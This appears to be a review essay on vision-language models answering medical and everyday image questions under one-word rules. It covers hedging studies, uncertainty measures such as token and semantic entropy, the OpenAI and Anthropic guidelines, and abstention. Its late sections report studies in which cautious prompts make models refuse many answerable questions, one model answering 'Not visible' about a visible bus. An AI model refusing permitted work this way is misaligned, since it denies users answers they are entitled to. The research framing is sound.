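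Models may also hedge too rarely for their hedges to be of much use. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the puzzle exchanges with images, GPT-4.1 asked a clarifying question on 3.5 per cent of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2 per cent and GPT-5 on 16.7 per cent. GPT-5 asked more often when the recorded move was wrong (22.3 per cent of turns) than when it was right (11.1 per cent). The other two models asked too few questions for a reliable comparison.

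The wording of an answer affects readers' scrutiny more clearly than their trust. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a moral judgement about an image, with an explanation in a hedged, neutral or confident tone. Most of the explanations contained a deliberate error. Compared with a neutral tone, a confident one lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39 per cent, while agreement and stated trust hardly changed. Asking users whether they trust a system may therefore not show whether they are checking its answers less carefully.

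### Clinicians and uncertain advice

Clinicians can often check an answer against the scan, so they may depend less on hedges than the puzzle readers did. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with CT or MRI images. Some worked alone, while others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

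Radiologists followed a wrong single diagnosis in only 25 to 31 per cent of cases, even though it came with little or no explanation. They followed wrong advice with reasoning about as often, in 30 per cent of cases. With the ranked list, they gave the model's wrong first choice as their own diagnosis in 63 to 80 per cent of cases. The list, which is one way to express doubt, seemed to make readers less critical. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete and discourage a doctor from thinking of a sixth.

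Reasoning raised the radiologists' accuracy the most, by 12.2 percentage points over working alone, compared with 5.0 for the single diagnosis and 2.5 for the list. Neither of the smaller gains was statistically significant. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not always on the same ones, so differences between the cases may explain some of the difference in how often radiologists followed wrong advice. The experiment did not test one-word answers (the single-diagnosis replies averaged 63 words) or vary hedges such as "probably".

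In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, directly displaying the system's uncertainty had little effect on clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses. Their average confidence rating was 7.82 when the system showed that it was confident and 7.69 when it showed that it was uncertain. These ratings do not settle whether the display changed what clinicians did, because a doctor can order another test without feeling less confident. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026), a review, warns that clinicians may ignore complicated uncertainty information and treat an output as simply correct or incorrect.

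Clinicians do value hedges when they read or write full text. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists praised a model's written reasoning for acknowledging uncertainty in difficult cases. They found that a bare label such as "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) saved almost no time, because they still had to read the scan again to locate and describe the finding. Since they reread the scan anyway, a missing hedge in a one-word answer could do only limited harm.

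Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied 62,811 sections of medical notes that AI systems had drafted from conversations with patients. When clinicians reworded passages, they added hedges to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all hedges from 3,135. Their most common substitution was to replace "likely" with "possibly". The list of hedges included ordinary words such as "or" and "if", so not every change concerned doubt, but overall the edits shifted towards more uncertainty.

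### What radiologists' hedges mean

Doctors who receive radiology reports are used to reading hedges. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,473 chest X-ray reports and found that 2,066 findings, about one in seven, were tentative. The most common marker of doubt was "or", as when a shadow could be one thing or another. It was followed by "likely", "may", "suggesting" and "cannot be excluded".

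The researchers had four AI models compare sentences in pairs and used the results to rank 42 phrases, from "most likely" at the top to "less likely" at the bottom. Two radiologists and four other doctors from specialties that receive such reports then judged 50 pairs of phrases. They agreed with the ranking on an average of 78 per cent of the pairs, with a range of 66 to 86 per cent between doctors.

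Doctors largely agree on which of two phrases is stronger, but much less on what probability a phrase stands for. Rabaey and colleagues note that earlier attempts to have experts rate phrases one by one gave inconsistent results. Context can also change the degree of certainty a phrase conveys, as in "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history". Numbers would avoid some of this ambiguity. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which people preferred to express uncertainty in words but to receive it as numbers.

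Hedges in medicine also serve purposes other than conveying a probability. In earlier interviews cited by Zhou and colleagues, clinicians said that phrases such as "low suspicion" can offer legal protection. A radiologist's hedge is therefore an imperfect signal too, but the receiving doctor has years of practice in interpreting such hedges.

### What a bare "Yes" asserts

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) draws on a linguistic account in which a hedge shows how committed a speaker is to a statement. On that account, the absence of a hedge can also be informative. If a radiologist who often writes "possible pneumonia" writes "pneumonia", the reader can infer that this case was clearer. The dataset that Rabaey and colleagues used likewise labels a finding without a hedging phrase "definitive".

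A missing hedge suggests certainty only if the speaker was free to hedge. Under a one-word rule, a model may reply "Yes" whether it would otherwise have written "Yes, clearly" or "Yes, probably". Readers who see only the output may not know about the rule, and so may not allow for this.

Lay readers seem to take plain wording as confident. In the puzzle study, participants rated the confidence of the original messages at 85.5 out of 100 and the chance that the move was right at 77.6, although about 64 per cent of the moves were wrong. Similarly, in the interview study *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee doctors in Germany described chatbot answers that sounded very certain and whose limits became clear only when the user challenged them. A one-word display usually gives the doctor no way to challenge the answer.

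Suppose a clinic's software sends every chest X-ray to MedGemma with the question "Does this image contain pneumonia?" and the instruction "Answer in one word". The doctor sees only the line "Pneumonia: No", not the prompt. When McLaughlin and colleagues used this prompt, the model answered "No" for 27 of 50 patients with pneumonia and for all 50 without it.

If the same rates hold in a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, about 54 of the 100 will get a "No", along with the 900 healthy patients. The chance that a patient with a "No" has pneumonia is then

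54 ÷ (54 + 900) = 5.7 per cent.

The chance of pneumonia was 10 per cent before the model answered, and "No" reduced it only to about 6 per cent. A radiologist with evidence this weak might write "pneumonia less likely". A doctor who reads "No" as definite could send 54 patients with pneumonia home untreated. The model's "Yes" is equally unhedged, but it was right every time in that test.

Showing the prompt would warn the doctor not to read certainty into the missing hedge, but it would not identify the 54 patients. Hedges might help identify them if the model could produce informative ones. The false impression of certainty is a separate problem. It comes from the doctor's experience of how radiologists write, so it would remain even if the model's hedges were unrelated to its errors.

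## Measuring uncertainty when the answer is short

A one-word "No" is less dangerous if the doctor also sees a warning that the model was unsure. The argument against one-word rules depends on the assumption that nothing else in the system supplies such a warning. Software can often supply one without a longer reply, by estimating the model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers or by asking it the same question many times. Developers can also choose a short format that lets the model express doubt. The uncertainty estimate is useful only if it separates wrong answers from right ones, which most studies measure by AUROC.

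### Token probabilities

Software that receives the probabilities for the first token of an answer can calculate their entropy, which rises as the probability spreads across tokens. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.55 and "No" 0.45, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), almost the maximum for two answers. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06. The model prints "Yes" in both cases, but the software can use the entropy to tell them apart without running the model again.

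*Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* includes a test of this method on bowel tissue. Sinhal and colleagues calculated the entropy of the five most probable tokens at the start of MedGemma-27b's answer. This entropy had an AUROC of 0.72 on the validation patches and 0.71 at the second centre. The probabilities the model wrote in its ranked list of three tissue types did worse, at 0.59 and 0.68. A single stated confidence figure scored 0.50 on the validation patches, no better than guessing. It took only four values, so most pairs of answers were tied.

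The entropy ranked errors just as well when Sinhal and colleagues rounded it to 16 levels, as many as the ranked list produced, so its advantage did not come merely from a finer scale. It also did better than checking whether five replies to differently worded prompts agreed, although that check used almost six times as many tokens.

Token probabilities do not always outperform stated confidence. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that on the same kind of tissue, Gemma-3's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 and 0.71 at two centres, compared with 0.67 and 0.69 for its label probabilities. Both signals had calibration errors of at least 0.46, far too high for either to be read as a literal probability. A clinic could use either signal to decide which patches to check first, but should not use it to tell a doctor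 that the model is "90 per cent certain".

On easier images, token probabilities can separate right answers from wrong ones very well. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL models on 100 photographs of food, with four possible names for each dish, and on blurred, dark and otherwise degraded copies. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence. These results may not carry over to scans, because the model was right 94 per cent of the time and many of its errors were on very dark photographs.

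Developers often store a model's parameters as 4-bit numbers to save memory. In the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, this cut the AUROC of the token probabilities from 0.95 to 0.80 but lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the drop in AUROC.

A low calibration error can be just as misleading. The uncompressed small model's stated confidence had a calibration error of only 0.011, but its AUROC was 0.56. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time and always reports 90 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find the errors because it is the same for every answer.

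Entropy also depends on the decoder's temperature setting, which sharpens the probabilities when it is below 1. At a temperature of 0.1, a split of 0.70 and 0.30 becomes 0.9998 and 0.0002, and the entropy falls almost to zero. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve open models on general image questions. On short answers, the highest token entropy in the reply had an AUROC of 0.62 at a temperature of 0.1. Running the model a second time at a temperature of 1 raised the AUROC to 0.75.

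Models can also write one answer as several tokens, such as "Yes", "yes" and "YES". *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) adds the probabilities of these variants and divides the total for "Yes" by the combined total for "Yes" and "No". This method discards any probability on "Unclear", as does a decoder that permits only those two words. That probability is a direct sign of doubt, so a developer may want to record it separately. The method also fails for models that reason before answering. The study could not score DeepSeek-R1-7B, because its first token belongs to the reasoning.

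If a developer has access to the probabilities, other parts of the system can supply some of the warning that a one-word answer leaves out. However, Sinhal and colleagues point out that many commercial services return only text. Customers of those services need a method that works without probabilities.

### Repeated sampling

Asking the same question several times, with random sampling switched on, reveals uncertainty through disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure that groups replies by meaning, so that two wordings of one diagnosis do not count as disagreement. If P(C) is the share of replies in group C,

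semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C).

One-word replies are easy to group by meaning, because every "Yes" goes in the same group. For longer replies, a second model usually has to judge whether two replies imply each other.

Suppose a model answers the pneumonia question "Yes" seven times and "No" three times. The semantic entropy is −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.61 nats. If all ten answers were "Yes", it would be zero.

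RadFlag compares the samples with a baseline, which is the answer the model gives at a low temperature:

RadFlag = 1 − (number of samples that agree with the baseline ÷ number of samples).

In the example it is 0.3 if the baseline is "Yes" and 0.7 if it is "No". In *RadFlag*, Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024) designed the method for whole X-ray reports, using GPT-4 to count how many sampled reports supported each sentence. For one report-writing model, 73 per cent of the sentences the method flagged were false, but it caught only 28 per cent of all false sentences. The formula above is a later adaptation of the method to short answers.

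Both measures have a blind spot. A medical model may repeat a wrong answer because the wording of the question suggests it, whatever the image shows. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *UniVRSE*, argue that semantic entropy misses such errors. Their earlier measure, vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE), therefore also samples replies to distorted copies of the image. If s is the list of group shares for the original image and s′ the list for the distorted copies, then

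VASE = entropy of softmax(s + α(s − s′)),

where α is usually 1. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total.

Suppose the original image again produces seven "Yes" and three "No" replies. If the distorted copies produce the same split, s − s′ is zero and VASE is 0.67. If they produce three "Yes" and seven "No", the adjusted scores are 1.1 and −0.1, and VASE falls to 0.54. A higher value means a greater risk of error, so answers that stay the same when the image gets worse are rated as riskier. *VIHD* (2026) uses a related method but alters the visual information inside the model while it generates the answer.

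These examples use each answer's share of the replies. Gautam and colleagues' software for *HEDGE* instead weights replies by their token probabilities and applies an extra exponential step. With ten equally probable replies, it would give the seven-to-three split a semantic entropy of about 0.09 instead of 0.61, so values from different programs are not comparable.

Sampling also gives only a rough estimate of a probability, and *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) notes that a precise estimate needs many replies. If a model gives "No" a probability of 0.10, ten samples will all be "Yes" about 35 per cent of the time, and the entropy calculated from them will be zero. The token probabilities would show the 0.10 after a single call.

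### How answer length affects the measures

Gautam and colleagues tested semantic entropy, RadFlag and VASE on three open models with four prompts, which asked for a minimal label, a short clinical phrase, a concise answer or one sentence. They used 451 questions about radiology images and 500 about endoscopy images (pictures from inside the digestive tract). The table gives the AUROC of VASE on the endoscopy images, where VASE used ten samples from the original image and ten from distorted copies.

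| Form of answer | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal label | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Short clinical phrase | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Concise answer | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| One sentence | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

With minimal labels, MedGemma's errors were almost undetectable, while error detection worsened much less for the other two models. On the radiology questions, the scores for minimal labels and clinical phrases were all between 0.70 and 0.77. Longer replies were not always easier to assess, and one-sentence answers were the hardest across both sets of questions.

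MedGemma's low score is partly due to how the software grouped the replies. For the scores in the table, a model grouped replies by checking whether they imply each other. When the researchers instead grouped replies by the similarity of their numerical representations, the score for minimal labels rose from 0.53 to 0.69. Bare labels such as "polyp" may contain too little information for the implication check. Another AI model judged which answers were wrong, and its mistakes may also have affected these scores.

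Seifi and colleagues isolated the effect of length more cleanly by asking twelve models the same 218 questions about everyday images, once with an instruction to give only the final answer and once with a request for a detailed one. Accuracy was almost the same, at 55.4 per cent for short answers and 54.6 per cent for long ones. The AUROC of token entropy was 0.74 for short answers and 0.57 for long ones, probably because a long reply contains many uncertain tokens that are unrelated to whether it is right. Requiring short answers can therefore make uncertainty easier to measure from token probabilities, although it also removes the words that would express that uncertainty.

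In another method, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and read the probability of "True". This method was less effective for short answers, which give the model less to judge. The AUROC was 0.63 for short answers and 0.73 for detailed ones. Averaged over all the tests, the AUROC rose from 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.75 for the largest.

The next table compares the main methods on the study's three sets of short-answer questions. It also gives the number of times the model must run for each question, including the run that produces the answer.

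| Method | AUROC | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 1 |
| Option to answer "unknown" | 0.61 | 1 |
| Token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.69 | 2 |
| Token entropy, temperature 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.73 | 11 |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 0.76 | 11 |

Kernel language entropy is a version of semantic entropy that allows replies to be partly similar instead of putting them in strict groups. It performs only very slightly better than token entropy and needs nine more runs. Sampling is particularly weak when the prompt lists the answers. On the two multiple-choice tests, the ten replies to a question formed only 1.4 and 2.3 groups on average, so many questions had an entropy of zero whether the model was right or wrong.

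### Discrete semantic entropy in radiology

The simplest form of semantic entropy works with commercial models that return only text, because it counts replies and ignores token probabilities. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 706 questions about medical images, asking each model every question 15 times. They rejected questions whose entropy exceeded a limit and measured accuracy on the rest.

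With the stricter limit of 0.3, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7 to 76.3 per cent, but the filter rejected 372 questions, more than half of the total. For GPT-4.1, the filter rejected 207 questions and accuracy rose from 54.8 to about 68 per cent. (The paper's summary gives 63.8 per cent, but its results for the two sets of questions combine to 68.3 per cent.) Of the remaining answers, about 79 of GPT-4o's 334 and about 158 of GPT-4.1's 499 were wrong.

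Much of the gain came from removing difficult kinds of question. For GPT-4o, the filter kept 114 of 125 questions about the type of scan, such as CT or MRI, and 84 per cent of those answers were right. It kept only 11 of 125 questions about abnormalities, and 4 of those answers were right. For GPT-4.1, it kept 31 questions about abnormalities, and 3 of the answers were right, a lower share than before filtering. The filter did better on a separate set of 206 clinical images where the model had to name the diagnosis. It kept 126 of them for GPT-4.1, and accuracy rose from 34.5 to 45.2 per cent, but more than half of the stable diagnoses were still wrong.

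The limit of 0.3 would also be too lax for yes/no questions. Wienholt and colleagues used logarithms to base 10, so the entropy for two possible answers cannot exceed 0.301. If a model replied "Yes" nine times and "No" six times, the entropy would be 0.29 and the filter would accept the answer. A developer who moves from open questions to a one-word rule would need a new limit.

### Short formats with room for doubt

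Developers can also change the reply itself, most simply by adding a separate field for confidence. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) uses a prompt for medical images that requires concise reasoning, one final answer and a confidence score in whole numbers from 0 to 100, each in its own labelled field. The reply remains easy to process because another program can read only the answer field.

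Models that have not been trained to report their confidence often do it badly. Seifi and colleagues found that 81 per cent of the usable replies gave the maximum confidence, whether or not the answer was right, and that nearly 10 per cent of replies did not follow the format. Larger models had the same problems. Training can help, as Senoglu and colleagues showed with MedGemma, but mainly on questions like those used in training.

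A ranked short list gives the model more ways to express doubt. If it writes "cancer 0.6, muscle 0.2, mucus 0.1", the missing 0.1 covers every other tissue. Sinhal and colleagues counted this remainder as a fourth outcome, which makes the entropy 1.09 nats. They recommend such a list over a single confidence figure for services that return only text. But on Gemma-3 the list did not separate wrong answers from right ones detectably better than chance, although the token probabilities from the same replies did. The list also worked much better for MedGemma at one centre than at the other, and the researchers could not explain why. A clinic would therefore have to test it on its own images.

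An "indeterminate" option lets a model express doubt in one word. Seifi and colleagues tested models on the same 218 questions and allowed them to answer "unknown" if they could not answer confidently. The models did so for 16.8 per cent of questions when told to give only the final answer, but for 3.3 per cent when told to answer in detail. The request for detail seems to have led them to attempt an answer instead of abstaining.

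The option to answer "unknown" works best alongside another measure. Treating every "unknown" as a warning and ranking the other short answers by a measure chosen to suit their length (mostly token entropy) raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.81. The "unknown" replies flagged some errors that the scores did not.

Radiologists already use short codes to express uncertainty. The American College of Radiology's BI-RADS system assigns each breast-imaging examination a category from 0 to 6. Category 0 means the examination is incomplete and the radiologist needs more images, or older ones for comparison. Category 3 means "probably benign", with a chance of cancer of no more than 2 per cent, and usually leads to another examination after about six months. A single digit can therefore express an abstention or a hedge. A model could output the same codes, but they would help only if it chose 0 and 3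 for the right patients.

A model can express uncertainty most fully when it describes the image and explains its answer before giving a label. Software can pass on only the label and store the explanation for the doctor. This format also avoids some of the accuracy loss caused by strict format requests. However, the probability of the label is harder to interpret. Once the model has written that the shadow is pneumonia, "Yes" may be almost certain to follow, even if the model could easily have written a different explanation. Sampling the whole reply several times would capture that uncertainty, but it requires more computation.

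### Stable answers that ignore the image

Every method that relies on a model's own probabilities or consistency can fail when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer or gives it consistently. In an example from Wienholt and colleagues, GPT-4o wrongly described an image as "Noncontrast MRI", and the entropy of its 15 replies was zero.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied a cause of such errors in *Consistent but Dangerous*. They put yes/no questions about chest X-rays to five versions of two medical models, reworded each question several times, and then asked it again without the image. They call an answer "dangerous" if it stays the same across all the rewordings and when the image is removed.

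On one set of questions, 721 of 732 answers from the model LLaVA-Rad were of this kind. About 82 per cent of them were right, largely because the correct answer to most questions in the set was "yes". The other 126 or so were wrong but would have passed a check for consistency across rewordings.

Training for consistency made the problem worse in MedGemma. On a balanced set of 98 questions, it cut the share of questions on which rewording changed the answer from 42.9 to 4.1 per cent, but the share of "dangerous" answers rose from 25.5 to 78.6 per cent. Across the models, entropy was lower on average for these answers than for answers that changed both when the question was reworded and when the image was removed. A filter based on entropy would therefore tend to remove answers that depended on the X-ray and keep answers that did not.

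The word "dangerous" overstates what the test can establish. Suppose a model reads X-rays perfectly but guesses "yes" when it has no image. Its answer will stay the same without the image whenever the finding is present, as it was for 81 per cent of the questions in the larger set. LLaVA-Rad's 98.5 per cent is well above that, but for other models much of the "dangerous" share could come from answers that did use the image.

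VASE is meant to detect answers that ignore the image, but it cannot detect the most extreme cases. If a model always answers "Yes" to both the original and the distorted images, its replies form one group and the score is zero, the same as for a model with excellent grounds for its answer.

Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend running each question once without the image, which takes little computation and needs no retraining. This can show a developer that a model relies on the wording of questions, but it does not identify which answers are wrong. In one retrained version of MedGemma, 99.6 per cent of the "dangerous" answers in the larger set were right, compared with 26.1 per cent of the consistent answers that changed without the image. A more precise test hides only the part of the X-ray that contains the finding. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*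 uses this test to separate correct answers that depend on the finding from those that do not. Someone must mark the finding first, so the test can help a developer assess a model but cannot be used to warn a doctor about a new patient's scan.

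## What a model should do when it is unsure and told to use one word

Developers can build uncertainty measures around a model, but the model still has to reply to the prompt it receives. Suppose a chest X-ray cuts off the lower lungs, the prompt is "Does this image contain pneumonia? Answer in one word", and the model leans slightly towards "No". It has four choices. It can comply with "No", use a word of doubt such as "Unclear", break the format with "No, but the lower lungs are missing", or decline with "I cannot judge this image".

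### The case for each reply

The argument for giving a one-word answer is that the developer knows how the system works, while the model lacks that information. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) notes that software usually needs replies in a precise format, and that a model used through OpenAI's programming interface cannot determine whether there is a separate end user or what that person sees. The developer may already record token probabilities or send every scan to a radiologist, in which case an added warning could break the software for no benefit. But the model cannot determine whether such a safeguard exists either. If there is none, answering only "No" leaves everyone unaware that the image was cropped.

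A model can answer "Unclear" and stay within the one-word limit, but this helps only if the developer has planned for that answer. A program that flags a scan only when the reply is "Yes" will treat "Unclear" as "No", and nobody will see that the model was unsure. The user also can't tell from one word why the model is unsure. The reason matters because retaking the photograph can help if it was blurred, but not if the disease doesn't show in images at all.

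The need to give a warning can justify a reply longer than one word. People who ask for one word usually want a quick answer, and few would want the model to leave out a fact that would change their decision. However, software may crash or misread the longer reply. A crash at least alerts someone, whereas a program that keeps only the first word silently discards the warning. Developers also cannot rely on a model that departs from a format whenever it sees a reason to.

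Declining makes most sense when the image gives no basis for any label, such as when the file is blank. But a model that declines too often is useless, and a person who gets no answer may guess.

A simple calculation helps to compare these choices. Let p be the probability that the model's likeliest label is right, L the harm if someone acts on it when it is wrong, and D the harm of leaving the question open. Answering does less harm on average than declining if

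(1 − p) × L < D.

With p = 0.9, answering is better only if a wrong answer does less than ten times as much harm as no answer. The model rarely has values for L or D, and its estimate of p may be poor, but the five situations below differ so much that rough values often suffice.

### Five situations

Nobody acts on the answers in a research benchmark, so the model should normally give one word. The researcher has asked for its best guess, and extra words make the results harder to compare. A missing image is an exception, because a guess would hide a fault in the test.

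In triage software whose scans are reviewed by a radiologist, the right reply depends on what "No" does. If it only moves a scan down the queue, a wrong "No" causes a delay, and complying may be reasonable. If it removes the scan from the queue, the radiologist never sees the error, so "Unclear" is the better reply, provided the software passes those scans to the radiologist. There could be many such errors, since MedGemma gave a one-word "No" for 27 of 50 pneumonia patients.

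Blind people ask for help identifying medicines, as in the VizWiz example. If someone asks "Is this my blood pressure tablet?" and the model is unsure, a wrong "Yes" could lead them to take the wrong drug, and a wrong "No" could lead them to miss a dose. They cannot check the reply against the picture. "Unclear" avoids both errors, but "Unclear, please turn the packet round" also tells them how to get an answer. The model should break the one-word format here, because no program has to parse the reply and a screen reader needs only a few seconds to read the extra words.

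A wrong answer could do much more harm when a forager asks whether a mushroom is edible. If eating a poisonous one is 10,000 times as bad as missing a meal, "Yes" is justified only when the probability that the mushroom is edible is above 0.9999. Identification from photographs has been far less reliable. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (Hodgson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2023) tested three phone apps on 78 specimens. The best app identified 49 per cent of the specimens and 44 per cent of the poisonous ones. Current models may do better, but a photograph can omit features that an expert would check, such as the base of the stem.

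The model could reply "No" even if it thinks the mushroom is probably edible. That follows the one-word format and protects the forager, but it misstates the model's view, and a forager who recognises the species may stop trusting the tool. "Unclear" is more accurate but easier to read as "maybe". A short warning not to eat the mushroom based on a photograph avoids both problems.

When a vehicle's software queries a model about whether the road is clear, only software reads the reply, and refusing to answer does not stop the car. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows why a system needs a planned response to uncertainty. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that an Uber test vehicle detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed,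 it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict her path. Like a vision-language model told to answer in one word, the software turned uncertain images into labels that other software acted on, although it was a different kind of system and had no one-word rule.

For a vehicle, "Unclear" should therefore mean "slow down". But braking for every shadow is also dangerous. Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to limit the effect of false alarms. Once the software recognised the danger, the delay used up most of the time left to brake.

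These situations support a rough default. If the rule allows any single word, a model whose evidence is too weak for the stakes should say "Unclear". If the rule allows only fixed labels, the model should comply when errors are tolerable or someone else will catch them, and add a short warning when a person could be harmed and nobody else will check. Vehicle software needs a permitted label for doubt, since it cannot use a warning. This default is hard to apply because "Answer in one word" gives the model almost no information about who will read the reply. A developer can fix that by describing the reader in the prompt and naming a word for doubt.

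### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the *Model Spec* the company's "formal framework for model behavior". For the first version, from 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Express uncertainty" and "respecting length limits" among the defaults, without saying which has priority when they conflict.

Later versions of the Model Spec rank instructions by authority: root rules, which nobody can override, then system rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions and guidelines. Even an implicit cue overrides a guideline. For example, a user's request for realistic pirate speech overrides the guideline against swearing. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version made "Express uncertainty" a guideline and placed avoiding factual and formatting errors one level higher.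 An explicit "Answer in one word" from a developer or user outranks a guideline, so on a plain reading the model should comply.

Other passages in the October 2025 version support giving a warning. OpenAI tells its models to respect the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and to disregard an instruction that seems to be a mistake. A model that cannot fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly, which could apply to a question about an unreadable X-ray. The overview also lists expressing uncertainty as a way to limit harm from errors such as incorrect medication dosages. Root rules cover behaviour that could cause direct physical harm, but they are mostly prohibitions, and it is unclear whether they would cover an honest but wrong "Yes".

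In 2025, the section on uncertainty also contained a rule of thumb that a model should communicate uncertainty whenever it should affect what the user does, taking into account the harm a wrong answer could cause. The section ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A strict yes/no rule removes the two hedged outcomes. The model must then either give no answer or risk a confident wrong answer for the chance of a confident right one. The ranking is not enough to decide between these options, because it does not specify how much worse one outcome is than another.

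OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a later update to the document, on 18 August 2026, that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Both changes could affect how models answer questions about poor-quality images, but the notes mention no rule for when a model is unsure and the required format does not let it say so.

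Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. It also asks Claude to follow the instructions of businesses that build on the model if they plausibly have a legitimate reason, but to give them less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. It says Claude should give users basic safety information or direct them to emergency services when someone's life is at risk, whatever the business's instructions are.

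That last rule supports warning the forager. It does not settle the triage case, where there is an obvious reason for the software to require one word and the risk to any particular patient is uncertain. It is also unclear whether a bare "No" conveys too much confidence when only a program reads it.

Neither company's rules settle the conflict in general, and models may resolve it differently. Anthropic compared twelve models from four companies on questions that forced a choice between two values. One question was whether an internet company should charge low-income communities less. Claude Opus 4 strongly favoured lower prices, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability. Those models are now old and the question was not about output formats, but a developer who switches models should test again how the new one responds to an unreadable image.

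### Prompts that tell models to abstain

The opposite instruction, to abstain when unsure, also has a drawback. *When Safety Overrides Vision* compared two prompts on the same everyday images. The default prompt was to answer concisely. The cautious prompt was to abstain if the image did not contain enough information, and to answer only when the evidence was clearly visible. The table shows the abstention rate under each prompt for 2,000 questions from each of three tests. VQAv2 questions are general, GQA questions are about relations between objects, and POPE questions are about whether an object is present.

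| Model | VQAv2, default → cautious | GQA, default → cautious | POPE, default → cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 32% | 0% → 28% | 0% → 56% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 7% → 44% | 4% → 40% | 6% → 36% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0% → 13% | 0% → 3% | 0% → 4% |

Some of the new abstentions were needless. When asked where a bus was, Qwen3-VL replied "On the street" under the default prompt and "Not visible" under the cautious one. But the rates in the table also include questions that the model had previously answered wrongly, so they overstate the loss of correct answers.

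The researchers then altered the network's internal state to suppress refusals while keeping the cautious prompt. On VQAv2, Qwen3-VL's abstentions fell from 32 to 9 per cent, while its right answers rose from 63 to 81 per cent and its wrong answers from 5 to 10 per cent. Most of the answers it had withheld on VQAv2 were therefore probably right. On POPE, abstentions fell from 56 to 1 per cent, while right answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30. POPE's questions are yes/no, so the added answers were no better than guesses. Either abstaining was justified on many of those images or the alteration made the model's answers less accurate.

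The study also found that the first word of an abstention still depended on the image, and took this as evidence that the model could see the answer. That does not follow, since a model that abstains because something is hidden must also use the image to notice that it is hidden.

*Dr. No* found a larger loss in LLaVA-1.6 on UNK-VQA, a multiple-choice test in which one option is "Unanswerable". A prompt that encouraged abstention raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 33.2 to 93.8 per cent but cut it on the answerable ones from 37.5 to 6.1 per cent. The prompt led the model to choose "Unanswerable" almost regardless of the question. That option was available with or without the prompt, so the problem was not the lack of a short label for doubt.

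### Steering and training

The same study tried steering, which changes a model's internal state while it reads the prompt but leaves its parameters alone. The researchers identified patterns of activity that were stronger when the model abstained and others that were stronger when it answered. They then boosted the abstention patterns and weakened the answering patterns, mainly on inputs that already showed signs of abstention. On UNK-VQA, accuracy was 31.5 per cent for answerable questions and 50.3 per cent for unanswerable ones. Steering lost far fewer good answers than the prompt did, but the model still missed about half of the unanswerable questions.

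Steering also did only slightly better than a simpler method, which rejected answers the model judged unlikely to be true and scored 30.4 and 48.5 per cent. In another test, the researchers paired each question with a version that lacked the correct option, and counted a success only if the model answered the original correctly and abstained on the altered version. The abstention prompt succeeded on 37.7 per cent of the pairs and steering on 30.2 per cent.

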